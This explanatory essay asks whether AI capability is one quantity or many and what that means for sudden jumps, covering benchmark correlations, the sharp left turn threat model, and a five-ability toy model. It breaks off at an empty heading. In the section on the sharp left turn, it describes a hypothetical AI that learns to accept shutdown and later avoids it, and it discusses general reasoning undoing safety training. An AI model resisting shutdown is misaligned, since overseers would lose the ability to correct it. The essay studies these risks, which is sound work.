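# Whether AI capability is one dimension or many, and what this means for sudden jumps

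## The question and the concepts it needs

An AI system's capability is what it can do when it tries, as distinct from what it tends to do. Developers and outside evaluators measure capability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems in a field such as mathematics or programming. They give the same problems to many AI models and mark the answers in the same way. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, as if they all measured a single quantity. Yet the same models can be far better than people at some tasks and worse at others that seem no harder. Whether capability is fundamentally one quantity or many affects what to expect from AI progress. It matters especially for a scenario that AI safety researchers call the "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities quickly extend to many new domains but its good behaviour does not.

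Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, measured how closely benchmarks agree in ranking models. For each pair of benchmarks, it compared the two rankings of the models tested on both. A rank correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73 across all pairs, 0.79 for pairs from the same field, and still 0.68 for pairs from different fields, such as coding and mathematics.

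Most of the evidence for unevenness consists of examples. Helen Toner's October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* described models that answered about half of a set of PhD-level questions correctly but struggled to say whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let Claude run a small shop for its employees. Claude chose stock, set prices and made sales, but it also passed up $100 for a set of drinks that cost $15, and sold metal cubes at a loss because it had not looked up what they cost.

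Those models are old, but newer ones are uneven too. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents new tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In one of them, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, even as their coding kept improving quickly.

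Such a profile is usually called "jagged". Ethan Mollick, who writes in *The Shape of AI* that he and his co-authors coined "jagged frontier" in 2023, meant that AI does some work very well and other work very badly, in ways that match poorly with human intuitions about difficulty. This comparison uses human abilities as the standard, and another species would find different strengths and weaknesses. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (Lewis, 2026) gives the example of a bat scientist, who would credit humans with astonishing vision and atrocious biosonar.

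### Correlation, general factor and principal component

Scores that rise together and profiles that stay jagged are in fact compatible. Suppose that four invented models take three tests, with these percentages of problems solved:

| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| B | 40 | 60 | 5 |
| C | 60 | 40 | 15 |
| D | 80 | 80 | 20 |

Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Here mathematics correlates at 0.8 with both coding and judgement, while coding and judgement correlate at 0.4. All three correlations are positive, so a model that is above average on one test tends to be above average on the others. But if an ordinary person scores 90 on judgement, even Model D, the best of the four on every test, falls far short. The correlations don't show this gap because they depend only on how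 the models' scores vary relative to one another. Halving every judgement score would leave them unchanged.

A principal component is a weighted sum of the test scores. The analyst picks the weights so that the first component accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible, and each later one accounts for as much as possible of what remains. In the example, after rescaling the tests to have equal spread, the first component gives mathematics a weight of 0.64 and the other two tests 0.54 each. It accounts for 78% of the variation and ranks the models A, B, C, D from worst to best. The second component is coding minus judgement (or the reverse, since the sign is arbitrary) and accounts for another 20%. Model B, a decent coder with very poor judgement, stands out on this component.

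A general factor is a statistical quantity that accounts for much of the variation across many tests. The idea comes from psychology, where people's scores on very different mental tests also correlate positively. Analysts usually infer a general factor when the first component is large and gives every test a positive weight. The positive weights are weak evidence by themselves, because they follow mathematically whenever all the correlations are positive. The share of variation that the component captures is more informative, but it depends heavily on which models are in the sample. All three tests would agree perfectly if only A and D had taken them, but coding would contradict the other two if only B and C had. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its own correlations, noting that models released years apart will rank alike on almost any benchmark, while models from a single year might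 not.

### Three separate questions

People who ask whether capability is "one thing" may be asking about ranking, causes or pace. The ranking question is whether a single scale puts models in roughly the right order for most tests. The causal question is whether one underlying ability produces the scores. The pace question is whether progress along the scale is smooth or comes in sharp jumps, meaning gains over a short time that are much larger than the earlier trend would predict.

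Being able to rank models on a single scale does not show that a single ability produces the ranking. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (the last word is a nickname for a smaller pattern in the scores, typical of Claude models) illustrates this with two imaginary worlds. In the "deep" world, one ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so developers can only raise that ability, which improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities that each need their own work, and developers do all of that work because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores look roughly the same in both worlds.

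Both have precedents. The program AlphaGo was superhuman at the board game Go and could do nothing else. Early large language models were trained only to predict the next piece of text, but they outperformed specialised programs on one language task after another.

The two worlds produce nearly the same benchmark scores, but the difference between them matters for forecasts. In the contingent world, developers have to invest in every percentage point on every benchmark, so broad progress lasts only as long as the investment does, whereas in the deep world some gains need no separate investment. Epoch AI proposes one way to tell the worlds apart, which is to find a benchmark for something very unusual and see whether it still correlates with the rest. But outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't say what would count as unusual. Experiments that train a model on one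 kind of task and then test it on another are more direct, because they change the supposed cause and look for the effect.

Knowing whether AI capability is one ability or many would not tell us whether it will improve gradually or suddenly. A single underlying ability could grow steadily, improving every benchmark without a jump, or it could jump and raise them all at once. Many separate abilities can also produce sudden change, because a job that needs all of them may stay out of reach until the last one is good enough. Individual abilities can also jump while the overall curve stays smooth. If twenty abilities each jump in a different month, their average rises quite evenly.

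### The choice of unit

A ranking doesn't include distances, so it cannot show whether progress was fast or slow. Measuring speed requires an interval scale, on which every unit represents the same amount. Celsius is an interval scale for temperature because the step from 1 to 2 degrees is as large as the step from 2 to 3. Lewis argues that no such scale exists for AI capability, and that the available numbers give a reliable order but not reliable distances. Similarly, if one pupil scores 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test and another scores 4, the first is probably better at mathematics, but it would be absurd to say 50% better.

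Three units are in common use. One is the percentage score on a benchmark. Another is an index that combines many benchmarks, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The time horizon, which METR introduced, is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. The same invented progress looks quite different in each:

| Release | Index | Benchmark score | Time horizon |
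|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 2 | 5% | 1 minute |
| Year 2 | 4 | 27% | 10 minutes |
| Year 3 | 6 | 73% | 100 minutes |
| Year 4 | 8 | 95% | 1,000 minutes |

All three columns describe the same models. The index rises by a steady two points a year. The benchmark score is calculated from the index using the usual S-shaped curve, score = 1/(1 + e^−(index − 5)), and appears to surge by 46 points in the third year, then slow as it nears its ceiling. The time horizon grows by 9 minutes, then 90, then 900, so each year's gain is much larger than all earlier progress combined.

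Time horizons appear to grow explosively partly because of how they are calculated, as *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) explains. A model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The standard method fits a curve in which the logarithm of the odds of success (the log-odds) equals α − β log₂ t, where t is the time a human professional needs, α reflects the model's ability and β sets how quickly success drops off. At a 50% chance of success the log-odds are zero, so the horizon is t = 2^(α/β). If β is the same for all models, every fixed addition to α multiplies the horizon by a fixed factor, so steady gains in α appear as exponential growth in minutes. The steady rise in α is an empirical finding that the formula does not guarantee.

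Equal steps on a logarithmic axis are not equal gains either, even though the axis turns the exponential into a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models with a more flexible curve and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are nearly all equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

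Plain minutes are an even worse measure of ability. Lewis points to Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor Opus 4.6, with 719. If capability were proportional to minutes, this one update would be a bigger advance than all the progress from the start of computing to Opus 4.5. Minutes may be a better rough guide to economic value, since employers pay for labour by the hour, but Lewis finds even that link loose.

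An index has no ceiling, but the ECI's scale is partly arbitrary. Epoch AI set it at 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5, and the spacing of all the other models depends on the S-shaped curve that Epoch assumes between capability and score. Lewis notes that a different curve fits the data about equally well. This is a fairly minor problem, because the ECI correlates at about 0.97 with the models' rank order, so changing the curve leaves the broad picture intact. Lewis worries more that the benchmarks change along with the models. If newer tests separate models more finely than older ones did, real progress could be slowing while the index keeps rising in a straight line.

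So a claim that capability jumped means little without a stated unit. Claims about concrete tasks and dates are more robust. If models failed at a consequential task in January and did it reliably in June, that remains true whatever scale we use. Lewis similarly advises asking, for example, whether AI is a major cybersecurity risk, and then looking at incidents and insurance premiums.

### The sharp left turn

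Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, described the sharp left turn in 2022. In this scenario, a system's capabilities generalise widely and fast, so that it begins to work well far outside its training, in fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, to a degree that would let it reshape the world. Meanwhile its alignment, or how well its aims and conduct match what its developers or users intend, fails to generalise with them. Multicore's short definition in *Sharp Left Turn*, a reference entry on the AI Alignment Forum, adds that the alignment properties that fail to generalise held at earlier stages.

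Soares imagines a developer that successfully trains an AI in many simulated games to accept being switched off. After the left turn, the AI is competent in situations unlike any of the games, and it starts to avoid shutdown. The earlier tests were accurate for the system at the time, but the developer drew false comfort from them. A later essay, also titled *Sharp Left Turn*, argues that readers often miss how specific the idea is. The idea is that growing generality breaks alignment through a particular mechanism, which is a stronger claim than that capabilities have so far generalised better than alignment.

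Despite its name, the sharp left turn may not have to be sudden. *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1* (Vika, Varma and colleagues, 2022) splits the scenario into three core claims: capabilities generalise to many domains, alignment techniques that used to work stop working, and humans fail to step in. It treats two further claims as optional, though they raise the risk: capabilities generalise in all domains at the same time, and they do so in a discrete transition. On this reading, a system could take the turn over months while people watched, if they could not repair its alignment in time.

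Recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, is a separate idea. Soares thinks it could lead to a left turn but is not necessary for one, since humans outstrip every other animal without being able to redesign their own minds. It can also happen without a left turn. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from a METR investigation that AI had probably already pushed Anthropic past Anthropic's own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", defined as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. This conclusion is about speed and does not show whether new abilities arrive together or whether alignment keeps up.

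Fast but steady progress also differs from a sudden jump. A quantity that doubles every four months, the rate Newsroom America gives for METR's original time horizons, grows eightfold in a year. Developers might well fail to keep pace with that growth, but anyone who knows the trend can predict the next doubling. A sharp jump in capability would be a left turn only if the system's alignment failed to carry over intact.

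## Arguments for and against a single core of general intelligence

A sharp left turn requires an AI's abilities to extend to many fields its training did not cover. Soares expects this because thinking well may be much the same skill in every field, so a system that learns it in one field can use it in the others. Critics doubt that intelligence has a single core of this kind, and some add that progress could be gradual even if it does.

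### Soares's attractor well

An AI trained to play many games, write programs and predict text has to form accurate beliefs and choose useful actions in all of these settings. Soares infers that very different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think, and compares this to arithmetic. The same few laws explain the right answers whether someone is sharing out apples or counting sheep. A learner who picks up those laws can apply them to objects that never came up in the lessons.

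Soares therefore calls good capabilities an "attractor well". A marble released anywhere on the side of a bowl rolls to the bottom, and training on many different tasks would likewise lead towards the same general way of reasoning. Nobody has to design this way of reasoning or know what it looks like, which would explain how natural selection produced general intelligence without foresight. A system can also be powerful without getting near the bottom. Human reasoning is far from perfect, but humans have an enormous range of skills that chimpanzees lack.

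Soares's main evidence is what humans have achieved. With machines, humans broke earlier trends among animals, flying far faster and higher and carrying far more cargo than any other species. They also reached the Moon, although natural selection had never favoured the better rocket engineers among their ancestors. Soares expects that an AI's most impressive feats will need no specific training either.

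The well has what Soares calls a free parameter, which is the goal the system uses its reasoning to achieve. Accurate beliefs help with almost any goal, so training improves them whatever the goal is. Nothing similar draws the goal towards what the developers want. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* that training corrects wrong beliefs because they lead to wrong predictions. But a wrong goal may lead to exactly the right behaviour in every training case, and then training does not correct it.

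Both writers illustrate this with evolution. Natural selection favoured inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly success at passing on one's genes, including through relatives. It gave apes hunger and sexual desire, which served fitness well in their surroundings. Humans later became able to understand fitness, but they did not adopt it as their aim, and they invented contraception. Yudkowsky adds that the break from fitness came late, with a burst of technology that upset many of the old conditions at about the same time, rather than following directly from farming.

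General reasoning could also undo earlier safety training, such as the shutdown training in Soares's example, because a system may work out that it cannot achieve much once it is shut down. *AGI Ruin* compares such training to teaching a system arithmetic and then insisting that 222 + 222 = 555. The exception might hold on familiar problems, but it would probably break on new ones, because everything else the system has learned contradicts it.

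The attractor well argument concerns the direction of progress and gives little evidence about its speed, since a marble can roll slowly into a well. It also doesn't establish how much of any skill comes from the shared core. Biology, for example, takes much specific knowledge and laboratory practice. If these make up most of a biologist's ability, an excellent general reasoner would still have to learn the field, and progress would come field by field. The comparison with arithmetic assumes that the shared core matters most, which is an empirical question.

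Soares says little about what would count against the theory. Correct answers to moral questions would not count against it, because Soares expects AI to get better at such tests before a left turn. A technical understanding of intelligence might, as might seeing AI pass certain capability thresholds without a turn, but Soares does not specify those thresholds in advance. Soares concedes that sceptics may therefore stay sceptical until it is too late.

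### Generality as all-or-nothing

Some alignment researchers go further and hold that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, with little in between, and that gaining it changes how the system works. They compare it to Turing-completeness. A computer is Turing-complete if it can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. A machine that falls just short can't do this, however fast it runs.

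On this view, human thought has a similar universality. People can form a concept of any mathematical object and can treat a complicated collection as a single object, as when they think of a long series of chess moves as a strategy or a mass of traders as a market. Pen and paper make up for limited memory. An AI would be general if it could keep building new concepts this way, rather than depending on a fixed stock of them, however large.

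It is hard to tell from a system's behavior whether it has a core of general intelligence or many separate templates. A language model told in a prompt that "vulpnftj" equals −1 can use this made-up variable in an equation, but it may only be putting a new name into an old template rather than learning something new. With enough templates, from solving equations to doing mathematics or philosophy, a model might handle nearly every problem people think to give it. Testing it on an unfamiliar game would then prove little, because the game might closely resemble several familiar ones.

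If the binary view is right, safety tests could mislead developers. A general component may have little influence on a model's behaviour when it first forms, just as modern humans lived as hunter-gatherers for thousands of years before they built cities. Developers who experimented on such a model would mostly learn about its older parts, and their alignment methods could fail once the general component came to dominate its behaviour. The binary view also rules out a safe specialist, because an AI able to invent a new field of mathematics would already have the machinery to invent new ways of deceiving people.

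The comparison with Turing-completeness supports this view less than it seems to. Turing-completeness is a sharp threshold, but crossing it doesn't make a machine powerful. Very simple machines can be Turing-complete, including a computer with only one type of instruction. If the threshold for generality is similarly low, AI may have crossed it decades ago, perhaps with the neural networks of the 1990s. All progress since then would consist of gradual gains in speed, memory and knowledge.

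A binary property can also depend on something that changes gradually. Suppose a system starts with *a* ideas and each idea leads, on average, to *r* more. If *r* is below 1, the total is a + ar + ar² + … = a/(1 − r), which is 2a when *r* is 0.5, 5a when it is 0.8 and 10a when it is 0.9. When *r* reaches 1, the total grows without limit. The threshold is real, but the total rises steeply before it, so observers would get some warning. The process would also join existing feedback loops, such as AI helping researchers to build better AI, and its arrival might not change the overall pace much.

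The history of AI also supports the critics. Logic, planning, strategic games, language and art all once seemed to require general intelligence, but developers automated each of them without it. AI systems have since produced important new mathematics, yet in METR's 2026 tests they were still worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This pattern would be surprising if every ability came from a single core. Defenders can reply that AI has not yet acquired that core and that the mathematics only recombined known ideas, but they could say this about almost any result.

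They also argue that people can always work out what an animal is doing and why. If human thought were not universal, we would expect some animals, such as octopuses, to carry out successful plans that no person could ever understand. This suggests that human understanding is very broad, although people could easily overlook what they cannot understand. It is weak evidence about how suddenly an AI would acquire the same breadth.

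Even if generality arrives suddenly, the first general system might be below human level, and developers could then study it before building a stronger one. Defenders of the binary view doubt that anyone would recognise it in time, because they expect developers to mistake it for a good non-general system and keep training it. Increasing its resources slowly would reduce this danger, as would tools that detect when a general component forms inside a network, if anyone can build them.

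### What human evolution can show

Humans are the only known case of general intelligence, so both the attractor well and the binary view depend heavily on how humans came to dominate other species. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) attributes human dominance to culture. Animals learn throughout their lives, but most of what they learn is lost when they die, and the next generation inherits little more than slightly different genes. Humans began to pass on a substantial share of their knowledge, so it could accumulate over generations.

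In a rough calculation, Pope assumes that a brain makes two learning updates per second and that a generation lasts 20 years, or about 1.2 billion updates per generation. Even if only one ten-thousandth of this learning reaches later generations, culture makes over 100,000 updates for each one evolution makes. These figures are assumptions, and the comparison treats a brain update and a genetic update as equally useful, but the gap is so wide that moderate errors would not close it. Human achievements could therefore have accelerated sharply even if brains improved smoothly.

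Pope finds no comparable bottleneck in AI. Developers put most of their computing power into training one large model, rather than creating billions of learners and deleting what each has learned before making a small change to the design. OpenAI, for example, trained smaller models before the single large run for GPT-4, and predicted some of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power.

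Companies often train new models from scratch, but reusing the work that went into earlier models would add little because each generation uses far more computing power than the last. If every model used ten times as much as its predecessor, for example, all the earlier models together would have used only about a ninth as much as the newest. Reusing that work would therefore not produce anything like the large gain humans made when culture let them build on what earlier generations had learned.

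This argument does not exclude fast progress, which Pope says could happen if AI contributed more and more to AI research or gathered its own new training data, for instance by running rapid biology experiments. Pope expects either to produce a less abrupt change than human culture did, and developers can experiment with early forms of both. Pope also expects the gains to be less general. Humans became capable in so many fields because science kept extending what each generation could learn from, and an AI would similarly need new data for new fields.

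The evolutionary story is probably too simple, however. Chimpanzees also pass on important knowledge, so culture did not begin with humans. General reasoning and rapidly accumulating culture seem to have appeared in humans at about the same time, which would be a strange coincidence if they were unrelated. Individual scientists and inventors have also made outsized contributions, which suggests that individual reasoning mattered as well as the transmission of knowledge.

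Pope also concludes that forecasts of AI should not use evolution, even as an illustration, because we understand its mechanism and that mechanism does not apply to AI. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this standard would eliminate most arguments from historical comparison. The objection is fair, but it supports only a weak version of the analogy: evolution shows that a large jump is possible, but we can't assume that AI training will repeat the causes of that jump.

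Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, agrees that evolution is a poor model of AI training but thinks that Pope leaves out most of what makes human culture powerful. Besides passing ideas on, people generate new ones, select the good ones and build on those. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, despite receiving no new data.

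Selection is the difficult step. AlphaZero, a program, learned chess by playing against itself, and the rules determined who had won. Proof-checking software can similarly determine whether a mathematical proof is valid. Moral philosophy, military strategy and business have no such automatic check, but people can still judge to some extent whether an idea makes sense, and their judgement improves with practice. Byrnes calls this ability "discernment" and expects a future AI to have it in every field.

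If Byrnes is right, the number of experiments an AI runs would be a poor measure of its progress, because a system with good judgement learns more from each experiment and can find overlooked results in published papers. That would weaken Pope's claim that new abilities need matching new data, but it would not show that the change must be sudden. In 2025, Byrnes judged that released models did not combine generation, selection and accumulation to any significant degree, and expected the transition to take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years.

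### Gradual progress and many parts

In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated whether AI progress would be sudden. Hanson regards intelligence as a messy collection of many parts. If he is right, improving one part helps only a little, and no single insight can provide them all. Hanson also expected the first human-level AIs to be uploaded human brains, which seems less likely now that machine learning has advanced so much faster than brain uploading. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes how Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, later became the main defender of gradual progress.

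In the 2018 post *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano argues that it is usually easier to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself. If many companies want an AI that can do research, and a mediocre one would already be valuable, someone should build the mediocre one first. The same applies to an AI that improves itself. Progress would then be fairly continuous even if intelligence had a single core, because developers would build a series of useful but weaker systems before reaching it. Christiano's argument therefore does not depend on Hanson's picture of the mind.

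Christiano explains the gap between chimpanzees and humans in a similar way. Evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, not for doing useful work or building a civilisation. A trait that hasn't been selected for can change abruptly once selection for it begins. AI companies already select strongly for useful reasoning, so he expects them to find an artificial equivalent of the chimpanzee that is much more useful than a real one.

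Gradual progress in this sense can still be very fast. Christiano argues that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact on the world sooner, since weaker systems transform the economy before superintelligence arrives. In a 2021 comment on Christiano's post, Yudkowsky called this framing disingenuous. Christiano expects AI to have changed the world greatly by the time superintelligence arrives, while Yudkowsky thinks the world may look fairly ordinary until just before then.

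Yudkowsky also doubts that competition is as efficient as Christiano's argument requires, because institutions often miss important opportunities, as governments did when they failed to prepare for Covid-19. Developers might likewise overlook a simple idea that makes AI far more capable, and whoever found it first would gain a large lead. A comment on *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* argues that simple changes that made chimpanzee-like animals better at accumulating culture almost certainly existed, since humans evolved, and that the disagreement is about whether human developers would miss changes of that kind.

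The smooth progress of recent years partly supports Christiano. One commenter on Byrnes's review expects capabilities to keep scaling fairly predictably, except in AI that improves itself. Predictable scaling would let developers learn from each generation of models and fix the gaps they find. A reply, which its writer admits is uncharitable, restates this view as the claim that no sharp left turn will ever come because none has come yet. Past smoothness is good evidence about more of the same kind of training, but weaker evidence about a new training method.

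### Ranking agents with many abilities

Critics of writers such as Ray Kurzweil and Nick Bostrom raise a philosophical objection to calling one AI "more intelligent" than another. They argue that these writers treat intelligence as a total order, which means that for any two agents, one ranks at least as high as the other. But if one agent is better at chess and another at translation, ranking them requires deciding how much each skill counts. With thousands of skills, most pairs of possible agents would have this problem.

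The usual reply compares intelligence to physical fitness. Some people sprint better and others jump higher, but the two abilities correlate, so it makes sense to call one person fitter than another. Similarly, AI designs could vary in countless ways and still lie close to a single line in practice. A design's position along that line would then be enough for some practical purposes, even though an exact description would take several measurements.

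There are several reasons to expect such a correlation. General methods may be easier to build than selective ones. For example, a program that learns to tell any two kinds of object apart is simpler than one that does so except when a picture contains a cat. Spending also tends to even out abilities. A car-maker has little reason to pair an excellent engine with a terrible gearbox, and an AI developer may likewise find it cheapest to improve a system where it is weakest. Finally, an AI that designs its successor might improve all the separate parts together.

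Only the point about general methods gives any support to a single core. Balanced spending would produce the same correlations in Epoch AI's "contingent" world, where every ability needs its own work. An AI that doubled each of a hundred separate abilities every generation would also grow exponentially, but its capability would still have a hundred dimensions. So the reply answers the objection but establishes only a rough ranking. Two systems with the same rank could differ greatly in the abilities that matter most for safety.

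### Which arguments need a single core

*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a 2018 review by AI Impacts, covers arguments for sudden progress, only some of which depend on a single core of general intelligence. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that matches people across most intellectual work.) AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, measures a jump by how many years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. Chess programs, for instance, gained a little over five years' progress at once in 2007. AI Impacts had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years across all technologies, so it looked for reasons to expect AI to be an exception.

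| Argument for a jump | Does it need a single core? | AI Impacts' main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence comes from one simple algorithm, and finding it brings a huge gain | Yes | Other simple inventions have rarely caused large jumps |
| Humans far surpassed other apes after small biological changes | No, since culture could also explain it | Evolution did not select for the things humans do best |
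| AI speeds up the research that improves AI | No | Feedback loops are common and rarely become fast enough to dominate |
| An AI that can replace a worker is already far better at parts of the job | No, it assumes uneven abilities | People can use machines for those parts earlier |
| Steady technical progress crosses a threshold where AI becomes much more valuable | No | Developers will pay more to reach a valuable threshold, which offsets much of the gain |

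AI Impacts found none of these arguments convincing but treated the matter as open. Its objection about thresholds also has limits. If guns became a hundred times more useful at a certain bullet speed, manufacturers would spend heavily to reach that speed, and the first such guns would be very expensive. Value for money would therefore not leap, even though bullet speed might. This is more reassuring about economic value than about danger, because a weapon or an AI can do great harm whether or not it was worth its price.

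Some sudden changes even require separate abilities. Vika and colleagues suggest that a model might improve steadily at many skills while one missing skill holds most of them back. Their example is situational awareness, a model's understanding of what it is and how its developers train and use it. A model that gained this could suddenly make better plans with abilities it already had. If there were only one underlying ability, a missing skill couldn't hold back the others.

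The same group describes other ways a system could start to improve itself faster than training improves it. It might keep written notes, search for better ways to prompt itself, or replace many specialised habits with a general method of learning. Only the last clearly relies on a common core. Accumulated notes, for example, could help a system a lot in one field and little in another.

The alignment half of the left turn depends even less on a single core. Byrnes imagines a designer who gives early humans drives such as hunger, curiosity and an aversion to pain, tests the design in Africa 100,000 years ago, and then leaves. The designer returns today and finds contraception, video games and people who take drugs to suppress their appetite. The drives are the same, but human inventions have created choices that the designer never tested. Major inventions in a few fields could have had a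 similar effect, even if people had remained bad at everything else.

Real developers have an advantage over this designer because they can watch their systems and intervene, but only while they understand the new choices about as fast as the AI creates them. Some more optimistic researchers argue that people often know what they want long before they know how to get it. Someone with no idea how to engineer a plague can still object to one, and could teach an AI to object too.

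Whether intelligence has a single core matters mainly because it affects the order in which abilities arrive. One proposed defence is to train a model to have good goals before a left turn, then rely on it to protect them as it becomes more capable. The model must then be able to think about its own goals and predict what could change them. If all abilities generalise together, it gains this ability only during the left turn, when its goals may already be changing. It might gain it earlier if abilities develop separately, since predicting how one's goals could change is probably easier than achieving them.

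## How uneven abilities affect the timing and size of jumps

The order in which AI gains abilities also affects when it can take over a whole job, since most jobs need several abilities at once. We can use a small invented model to compare an AI that gains its abilities together with one that gains them years apart. The model's numbers are illustrative, not forecasts.

### A job that needs five abilities

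Imagine a job that needs programming, planning, checking results, reading images and remembering earlier work. An attempt succeeds only if all five abilities work. Each ability's reliability, meaning the chance that it works on a given attempt, follows an S-shaped logistic curve:

reliability = 1/(1 + e^(−(t − m)/0.5))

Here t is the date in years and m is the midpoint, when the ability works half the time. The scale of 0.5 years means each ability takes about 2.2 years to climb from 10% to 90% reliability. In case A, all five midpoints fall in year 3. In case B, the midpoints fall in year 1 for programming, year 2 for planning, year 3 for checking, year 4 for image reading and year 5 for memory. If failures are independent, the chance of completing the job is the product of the five reliabilities.

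| Year | A: average ability | A: whole job | B: average ability | B: whole job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | under 1% | 13% | under 1% |
| 2 | 12% | under 1% | 30% | under 1% |
| 3 | 50% | 3% | 50% | under 1% |
| 4 | 88% | 53% | 70% | 5% |
| 5 | 98% | 91% | 87% | 43% |
| 6 | 100% | 99% | 97% | 86% |

The average rises from 10% to 90% in about 2.2 years in case A and 4.4 years in case B. For success at the whole job, the same rise takes about 1.7 years in A and 1.9 in B. Unevenness therefore doubles the time the average takes to rise but adds only about three months for the whole job. It also delays success at the job, which reaches 50% just before year 4 in A and just after year 5 in B.

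In case B, the final rise stays steep because programming, planning and checking almost never fail by the time memory starts to work. Multiplying by their success rates, which are close to 1, changes little, so the job's success rate mostly follows memory's. Wider gaps between the abilities make little difference to this steepness. With two years between midpoints, the job takes 2.1 years to make the climb, while the average takes 8.1.

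How quickly AI becomes reliable at the job depends mostly on how quickly the last ability improves. The model's figure of about two years for this is an assumption. If memory took ten years to become reliable, AI would take about as long to become reliable at the job, however good its other four abilities were.

Case B gives more warning, because the average passes 10% about 3.4 years before the job does, compared with 1.4 years in case A. But the average is a poor guide to how close the job is. An average of 70% corresponds to a 17% chance of completing the job in case A and only 5% in case B. In case B, a test of memory alone would be more useful, since its score would pass 10% a little over a year before the chance of completing the job reached 50%.

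### A jump in one job and a jump in all of them

A sharp left turn involves many fields, so a sudden gain in one job would not qualify. To see how broad a jump could be, we can treat each combination of the five abilities as a separate job, which gives 31 jobs. In case A, AI reaches a 50% chance of success in year 3 at the jobs that need one ability, and less than a year later at all 31.

In case B the jobs arrive over about four years. Programming makes one job possible, planning adds two more, checking adds four, image reading eight and memory sixteen. Each job still arrives fairly suddenly, but at different times. Memory adds more than half of the jobs because it arrives last, and no job that needs it is possible until then. If jobs needed at most two abilities, there would be 15 jobs and memory would add only five.

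Uneven abilities can therefore produce a broad jump if many jobs lack the same thing. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* describes a related picture, in which general intelligence is like a machine that becomes far more powerful once someone adds the last gear. Under the attractor-well argument, we would expect something closer to case A, where abilities arrive together because they share a cause. We could not tell which is right from a record of sudden gains in single jobs, since both cases produce them.

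Unevenness also affects how capable an AI is when it first does the whole job. AI Impacts gives the example of self-driving cars, which might be far better than people at noticing bicycles by the time they are safe enough to drive everywhere. In case B, programming has four more years to improve than memory does. Reliability cannot exceed 100%, but speed and quality can keep improving, so the first AI able to do the job alone might be far better than people at most of it.

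*On Jaggedness* (2026) warns against judging AI by its worst performance. If abilities are very uneven, AI will be far above human level on average by the time its worst ability matches people's, so a critic who waits for the last basic mistake to disappear will be very late to notice how capable AI has become.

### Bottlenecks and reverse salients

Mollick's *The Shape of AI* describes the same pattern in real products. For over a year, AI models had been able to turn a book into a good outline for a slide presentation, but image generators were too poor to draw the slides. The models had to build the slides by writing code, and the results were dull. Google removed this bottleneck in late 2025 when it released Nano Banana Pro, a much better image generator, which let its NotebookLM application draw each slide as a single picture.

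Mollick calls such bottlenecks "reverse salients", a term from Thomas Hughes, a historian who studied how electric power spread. A salient is a part of a military front that has pushed ahead of the rest, and a reverse salient is a component that lags behind and holds back a whole system. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) explains that generators, transformers, light bulbs and motors each posed problems of this kind. Many inventors worked on these problems at once, and they often found solutions independently at about the same time.

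AI companies also concentrate on whatever holds their products back, and Mollick thinks mathematics improved quickly for this reason. In the five-ability model, extra work on memory could move the midpoint for memory from year 5 to year 4. The job would then reach a 50% chance of success in about year 4.5 instead of 5.1, a gain of less than a full year because image reading would still be unreliable. Such work also makes the abilities more even, which moves case B towards case A.

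Uneven abilities also make the timing of jumps harder to predict. Past progress on an ability is a poor guide to future progress if developers neglected it and then assigned their best people to it. Mollick expects "many lurches" and little warning of each. But if AI follows the pattern in Hughes's history, competitors may solve the same problem at about the same time, making one company less likely to gain a long lead.

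The slide example is only one case, and people notice bottlenecks that disappear more readily than those that persist. Mollick points out that in 2025 language models still did not learn permanently from new tasks, and that this might be harder to fix than companies expected. Some bottlenecks have nothing to do with AI's abilities. If AI finds ten times as many promising drugs, researchers still have to recruit patients for clinical trials and wait for the results, so AI's abilities could jump without a similar jump in the number of approved drugs.

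### Failures that are not independent

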